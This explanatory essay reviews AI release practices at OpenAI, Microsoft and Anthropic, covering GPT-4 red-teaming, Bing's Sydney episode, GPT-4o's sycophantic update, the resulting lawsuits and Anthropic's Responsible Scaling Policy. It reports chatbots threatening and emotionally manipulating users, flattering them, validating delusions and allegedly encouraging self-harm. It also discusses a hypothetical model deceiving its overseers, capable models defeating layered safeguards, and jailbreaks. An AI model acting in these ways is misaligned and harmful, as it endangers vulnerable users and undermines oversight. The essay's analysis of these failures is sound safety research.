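Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research and had begun deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It was less worried that customers would misuse Claude than that demonstrating a more capable model would speed up everyone's progress. Monitoring customers could not have reduced that risk, because it came from the effect on competitors.

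OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, calling it the latest step in its iterative deployment. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, was only modestly better than those developers could already pay to use, but now anybody could talk to it. Within five days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had a million users. People soon found ways around its refusals and noticed many errors that it stated confidently, and OpenAI used their feedback in training its next model.

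That model, GPT-4, had already finished training. OpenAI then spent more than six months working on it before public release, according to *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). From August 2022, the company recruited over 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to adversarially test early versions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version would explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical at home, and OpenAI collected further training data to make the model refuse. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for prohibited content. Training on data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, also helped raise its score on OpenAI's factual tests by 19 percentage points.

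OpenAI itself described limits to its preparation. Its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the way it found them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. They tested early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier. Users could still get prohibited answers with carefully written prompts.

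Some members of the public had already used GPT-4. On 7 February Microsoft had introduced a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and begun admitting people from a waiting list. Within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could cause the model to behave in unintended ways and that it had not fully expected people to chat with a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February it capped conversations at five turns. In March it confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4.

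Testers who ask a chatbot one question at a time will not find a fault that develops over a two-hour conversation. Microsoft argued that it could not have perfected such a product in the laboratory, and the speed of its repair supports learning from use. The harm was also mild, and Microsoft could reverse it by changing a setting. But the company had some warning, because a user of a test version had complained on its support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude and abusive. The small trial had produced evidence of the problem, and Microsoft released the product more widely without having fixed it.

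### OpenAI's argument from continuous progress

After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI argued that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory. It explained its reasons most fully in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The argument depends on how AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person.

OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive at a distinct moment, when systems that solved toy problems would give way to systems that changed the world. If progress is discontinuous in this way, developers can't learn much about a dangerous future model from everyday use of today's models, because the two are too different. They can only practice by treating a weak model as though it were a strong one. OpenAI cites its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example of this.

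OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each model resembles the next, so releasing one reveals faults and abuses that help predict its successor's. Release also lets the public benefit from the technology and get used to each improvement before another arrives. OpenAI concludes that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

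Continuity alone does not support the conclusion. Capability can grow smoothly while users experience it in jumps, because they see only the models that a company releases. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*) that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that.

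OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on most of a set of programming problems quite well. But GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, up from the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5. It also reversed the trend on a task where larger models had been doing worse, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict.

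Steady improvement can produce a sudden ability. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 50 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 200 attempts. A successor that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in about 60% of attempts. Customers' use of the first model would have given its developer almost no experience of successful break-ins, even though the second would manage them routinely.

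A failure may also appear without a recognisable, milder version in earlier models. Developers can track bad medical advice as it becomes less frequent or less severe from one model to the next, but deception might develop differently. If a model tries clumsily to mislead its overseers, they catch it and the developer trains the behaviour away. If a later model deceives them competently, its conversations will look like an honest model's, and the developer may mistake the improving record for success. No one has shown that models will develop this way, but records of use could not rule it out.

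OpenAI's account of the discontinuous case is also too narrow. Besides rehearsing with weak models, a developer facing a sudden jump could test each new model in isolation, as OpenAI proposes for dangerous systems, or postpone training the next one. Nor does a developer have to decide in advance whether progress will be gradual or sudden, because a modest chance that the next model will be a large jump is enough reason to keep the early stages of its release small.

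### The argument over GPT-2's history

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. In posts that Nolan reports, he said the model's release was wholly consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released it incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time. He said none of that caution had depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

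The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by pointing to fake news, spam and impersonation, dangers that people could cause with that very model and that don't depend on a theory of AGI. Still, both accounts oversimplify the history. OpenAI did mean GPT-2 partly as practice for later and more dangerous models. It also hadn't announced a sequence of releases in February, and MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that it revised its stance in May.

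OpenAI seems to have edited the passage. In the version the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI treated its systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power" and "didn't release" GPT-2. In the version on OpenAI's website, the caution is "outsized" and the company "initially didn't release" the model. The new wording is more accurate, though it still attributes the caution to outdated beliefs.

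Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought the passage set up a burden of proof in which safety concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". The objection is serious, because GPT-2's harmless outcome is weak evidence about whether the decision was sound. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use a machine that wrote plausible news, publishing the weights could not be undone, and the delay had few drawbacks. Checking for nine months was reasonable on those facts, even though the checks found almost nothing. If OpenAI counts every such result as a false alarm, it will learn to stop checking.

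Mowshowitz makes the same point about hindsight and adds that iterative deployment is meant to test a theory of harm "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". GPT-2 doesn't fit that description well, since nobody could turn off its weights once they were published. His distinction between open and closed releases fits the later models better. He accepts that releasing hosted models was, on balance, helpful as of 2025, but only if developers use what they learn "to figure out when to stop".

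Mowshowitz expects progress to include what he calls phase changes, when existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He argues that the worst could come when greater capability makes a model both more dangerous and better at evading its safeguards. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, such as safety training, testing and monitoring, all of which would have to fail before an accident. If four layers each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000, but if one skill defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten. Mowshowitz thinks highly capable models would be much closer to the second case.

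Mowshowitz also challenges the statement's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that people judged ChatGPT's release as harmful or instructive depending on whether they expected progress to be sudden or gradual. Mowshowitz thinks the release mattered mainly because it set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Those effects would be the same whether progress was smooth or not, and Anthropic had hoped to avoid them by keeping Claude in the laboratory. He regards iterative deployment as primarily a business decision for every developer, which a safety argument happened to support for the time being. If he is right, the approach will be tested when the safety argument no longer supports it, because a company that earns money from each release has a reason to keep believing that progress is gradual even after the evidence suggests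 otherwise.

Other critics rejected the method more broadly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before a developer has dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered the approach an excuse for releasing models without proper isolated testing. Their criticism applies well to Bing but is less fair to GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for months. It also does not explain how a laboratory could have discovered the misuses of GPT-3 that nobody had thought to look for.

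OpenAI concedes much of this in its own statement. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". It says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that it aims to develop some safeguards while the danger is still far from deployment. It accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. It also says it may be wrong about how progress will unfold.

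These concessions bring the statement much closer to speculative planning than its account of GPT-2 suggests. But OpenAI doesn't say what evidence from use would make it stop releasing more capable models, and leaves the criteria for deployment to its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, a month after publishing the statement, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

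## GPT-4o: shortened testing and an update withdrawn within days

Almost a year before that update, critics had objected to how quickly OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, and it was the company's first big chance to apply the tests for catastrophic risks in its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed those tests into a single week to meet a deadline OpenAI's leaders had set.

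Three people told the newspaper anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, also described rushed safety work before shipping dates, but he had left in February, so he can't have witnessed this launch as an employee.

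OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations revealed anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model was ready.

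The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence. Testers find it hard to report bad results when doing so will cancel a launch, and here bad results would only have changed which version was released. But the plan didn't give more time to the people who had to interpret the results. The preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the scores and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

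The article is stronger evidence that OpenAI rushed the testing than that GPT-4o was dangerous. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and the Post reported no dangerous ability that the tests had missed. OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing in future.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions.

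OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a much more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin". In a blog post with the same title as the second, Willison (2025) compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

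OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o by training them on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

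An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Lowering that weight to 70% leaves the honest answer just ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second change of the same size lowers the weight to 60%, and the flattering answer then leads by 0.72 to 0.68. Engineers who tested each change separately would have missed this, because either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead.

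OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. It tested the model with sets of prepared questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. They seemed to like it, based on how their ratings, preferences and patterns of use compared with those of people who had the old version.

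OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it in that trial, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Enrolling more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

Experienced OpenAI staff spend time with each new version before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for and no pre-launch test measured. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage flattery, but its research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

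OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". As with Bing two years earlier, the developer had a warning before the wide release.

Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. The flattering version had been in full release for about four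 days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

### What more time would have caught

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline, and the company hasn't said it was in a hurry that April. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the charge about release dates than OpenAI's critics sometimes assume.

The sycophancy was also common enough for a test to catch, since ordinary users noticed it within days. If, for example, one in four answers was plainly sycophantic, a tester who read 20 independent answers had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI needed someone to score the answers for flattery, which would have taken days at most once the company had a test.

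An extra week could also have let the uneasy testers work out what was bothering them. They might have shown both versions the same messages from people with a hopeless business plan or a grandiose belief, then counted how often each version encouraged those people. But a delay is useful only if the results can stop the launch, and OpenAI did not formally treat personality problems as a reason to stop one. The company has since committed to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

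The pace of releases may also have contributed, though less directly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, each combining many small adjustments. It expected this one to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. A company that releases updates this often will find it hard to treat each one as a decision that could go badly.

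Some of what OpenAI learned could only have come from use. It said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year before, and laboratory tests could not have measured how many people did so. A short trial also could not have shown how months of agreement affect a person who is lonely or ill. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But it did not need data from millions of users to foresee that a model that agrees with everyone will sometimes agree with a delusion.

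### A small share of 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations show signs of a crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a tiny share is a large number of people. The last column of the table shows how clinicians judged a revised GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on deliberately difficult conversations.

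| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Reduction in undesired answers, revised GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million a week. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a great deal. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce about 800,000 false positives, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

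The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any population of 800 million includes many people in distress, and OpenAI counted users who showed signs of it, whether the chatbot had made them worse, helped them or made no difference. The estimates date from six months after the rollback, so they don't measure the effect of the April update. They do show that the developer of such a popular product can't treat users in crisis as unusual.

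OpenAI used its findings much as the theory of iterative deployment recommends. With more than 170 clinicians, it defined good and bad answers, retrained GPT-5 and wrote new tests. On the test for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the revised one. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it built the new tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the 27% does not describe ordinary use. The experts agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers they rated.

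However, OpenAI was slow to change its release process. It acknowledged in May that the process did not include its work on emotional reliance. Tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide became standard only in October, after the August version of GPT-5 had come out.

### The lawsuits

By then, families had begun suing OpenAI. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of the cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. All of them arise from GPT-4o,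 according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. Coordination puts the cases before one judge because they raise common questions, and does not mean that the court believes the claims.

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports on several lawsuits filed in November 2025. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week because Altman had learned that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May 2024. He allegedly ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier. The Post's article supports the claims about the one week of testing and the pressure to launch, but does not mention Google's plans as a reason for the rush.

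Even if a court accepted all of this, the plaintiffs would still have to connect the shortened testing to the deaths. The tests OpenAI compressed covered catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, so months more of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal person over hundreds of conversations. The plaintiffs have a better argument if a longer schedule would also have given OpenAI time for other kinds of tests.

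The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025, and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. That period began four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o and ended two months after it withdrew the flattering update. If the allegation is true, neither the hurried launch nor the update can fully explain the failure.

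In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o and restored an earlier one. When it tried to retire the model altogether in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died that month. They allege that GPT-4o drew up schedules for reducing her medication to nothing and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

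In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, so it falls outside product liability law. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026 when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting.

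A one-week test is much more important evidence in a negligence claim than in a strict product liability claim. Negligence requires plaintiffs to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and they can win even if its maker was careful.

The courts have so far decided narrower questions. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one brought in state court for his mother's estate, but the judge found the two different enough for both to proceed.

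Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, analyse the eight complaints, which mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Citing whistleblowers among others, the states also allege that the company rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The states treat sycophancy as a way of keeping people hooked, whereas OpenAI has described it as an accident of training.

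By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that day that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

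### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, two weeks before the flattery update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. The report added broader support to the charge about testing time. OpenAI had promised more time only nine months earlier. The company replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

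Both statements can be true. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, and spreading them over six months would reveal nothing more. Automation helps less when a person notices something strange and has to work out what it means. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Suppose a team has a 1 in 60 chance each day of discovering a particular hidden ability. It has an 11% chance of finding it within a week and a 95% chance within six months. A team 26 times as large could have about a 95% chance within a week if its members did not duplicate each other's work. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of testing unless we also know how many people were testing and what they were free to try.

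Late safety reports are easier to document than shortened testing because the release and report dates are both public. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a short summary of the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in late August.

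Until a developer publishes its report, customers and outside experts can't check its reasoning, and by then millions of people may be using the model. The developer may still have run the tests. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that it regarded the early version as experimental. But a company that had finished its analysis before launch would have little reason to wait weeks to publish it, so a long delay raises the question of how complete that analysis was.

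None of this evidence directly shows that commercial schedules make developers underestimate risk. To show that, a critic would need to establish what the company believed about the risk at launch, that the true risk was higher, and that more testing would have changed the company's mind. Reports about the 2024 launch show that OpenAI was under time pressure, but not that it misjudged the risk. It did misjudge the risk in April 2025, but by its own account this was because it lacked the right test and trusted the wrong numbers. GPT-4 also gives critics little support, since OpenAI tested it for months and an early version still misbehaved in Bing.

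The available cases are also a skewed sample. Employees who think the testing was adequate seldom talk to reporters, and a rushed model that does no harm attracts no lawsuits. Secrecy skews the sample the other way, because outsiders learn of a shortened test only through a leak or court-ordered disclosure.

A developer could produce better evidence by continuing its tests for several months after a launch and publishing any result that would have changed its decision. If the extra months regularly turned up nothing, the short schedule would be much easier to defend. The lawsuits may reveal some of the same information, since plaintiffs can seek internal records showing what OpenAI's testers wrote before May 2024 and April 2025 and who read it.

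## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: planning by capability thresholds

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and no rule that a bad test result would stop the launch. Anthropic had been trying since September 2023 to set such tests and rules in advance for much more serious harms. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the fullest attempt by any developer to plan for dangers that no model yet poses.

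Anthropic modeled the policy on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, set out safeguards for models of a given ability. ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Unlike the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels, the models that the higher ASLs would cover did not exist yet. Anthropic admitted in the first version of the policy that this meant "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

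The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do X, Anthropic had to have safeguards Y in place before launching it or training a more capable one. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause or delay.

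Such a commitment works only if the developer notices X in time. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months and to build in a buffer. A model that passed should stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase, no model could reach that level between tests.

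In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would speed up its own work on safeguards by making launches depend on them, and that other companies might copy it. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too. It expected that no single company could provide some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model against misuse by hostile states, but it hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

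Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists several problems with the first year's tests, which the company found in a 2024 review. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as keeping the best of many attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no technique for predicting abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, but without a reliable buffer the policy could not guarantee a warning before a model became dangerous.

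Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. It extended the interval between tests to six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the three-month interval had forced teams to test so often that the quality of testing suffered. It also dropped the numerical buffer and the fixed list of tests, and required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

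### From a biological threat to a safeguard

One threshold, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

In the threat model behind CBRN-3, large numbers of people get access to a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single technique that bypasses the safeguards for almost any request, than through theft of the model. Anthropic therefore had to find out whether a model's help could make a novice dangerous, and then stop novices from getting that help.

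For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do with the model. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered a public set of biology research questions, as METR recounts.

Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards for a model that reached the threshold. It would adjust access for each customer, so that a vetted research group could have fewer restrictions. Classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would follow, with a cheap model scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to a stronger model. If somebody still found a jailbreak, a response team would retrain the classifiers against it. Anthropic also planned security measures against theft, including a rule that no one could access the model's weights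 without another employee's approval.

The weak point in Anthropic's threshold is the imprecise word "significantly". OpenAI's equivalent threshold requires "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed any of these thresholds.

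### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It had not established that the model had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, quotes the company's explanation that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

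Suppose planners define "significant" help as raising the share of novices who can complete a dangerous task by 5 percentage points. A trial finds an increase of 4 points, with a margin of error of 6, so the true figure could be anywhere from −2 to 10, on either side of the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only when a model is shown to be dangerous would do nothing, while one that adds them unless the model is shown to be safe would act. The October 2024 rewrite had put Anthropic under the second rule.

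A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would take time and many volunteers. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one, researchers need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

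Anthropic says that introducing ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations, though it gives no figure. Some customers with legitimate work in biology and chemistry were also affected, since they may need an exemption from the classifiers. These burdens seem modest compared with a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and Anthropic was right to accept them without waiting for proof.

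About a week before the release, however, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to protect against. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal the model and that a jailbreak was a more likely route to mass misuse. This argument fits the threat model, but a safeguard fixed in advance is less convincing if the developer can revise it days before it applies.

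Requiring proof of safety also becomes less informative as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It could protect its own models despite the uncertainty, but it had little hope of persuading a sceptical government or a rival with evidence it found inconclusive itself. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in 2026 over its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

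Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, though the policy did not yet require one.

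### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go much further and protect these models against well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

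The remaining commitments to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a year that would normally bring a ninefold increase in effective compute instead brings an 81-fold increase, equal to two years of normal progress.

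If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It does not promise to wait if a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and when the public might most want a developer to slow down.

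The new policy relies heavily on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, along with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on. The goals are not binding, though GovAI notes that Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Anthropic has met some of these goals early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Anthropic reports that it finished in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. This goal was demanding and its result was measurable, whereas an earlier goal required Anthropic only to launch some ambitious security projects, which is much easier than completing them.

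Anthropic gives three reasons for abandoning the old structure: ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for action, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for higher levels by itself. RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

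Anthropic had weakened the commitment before, when it removed its undertaking to prepare financially for a pause. No other developer reviewed by Collman, Rogero and Brewer had made such an undertaking, and they objected to its removal in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which writers speak only for themselves. Because Anthropic dropped first the preparation for a pause and later the promise itself, it looks as though the company found stopping less and less acceptable as its business grew.

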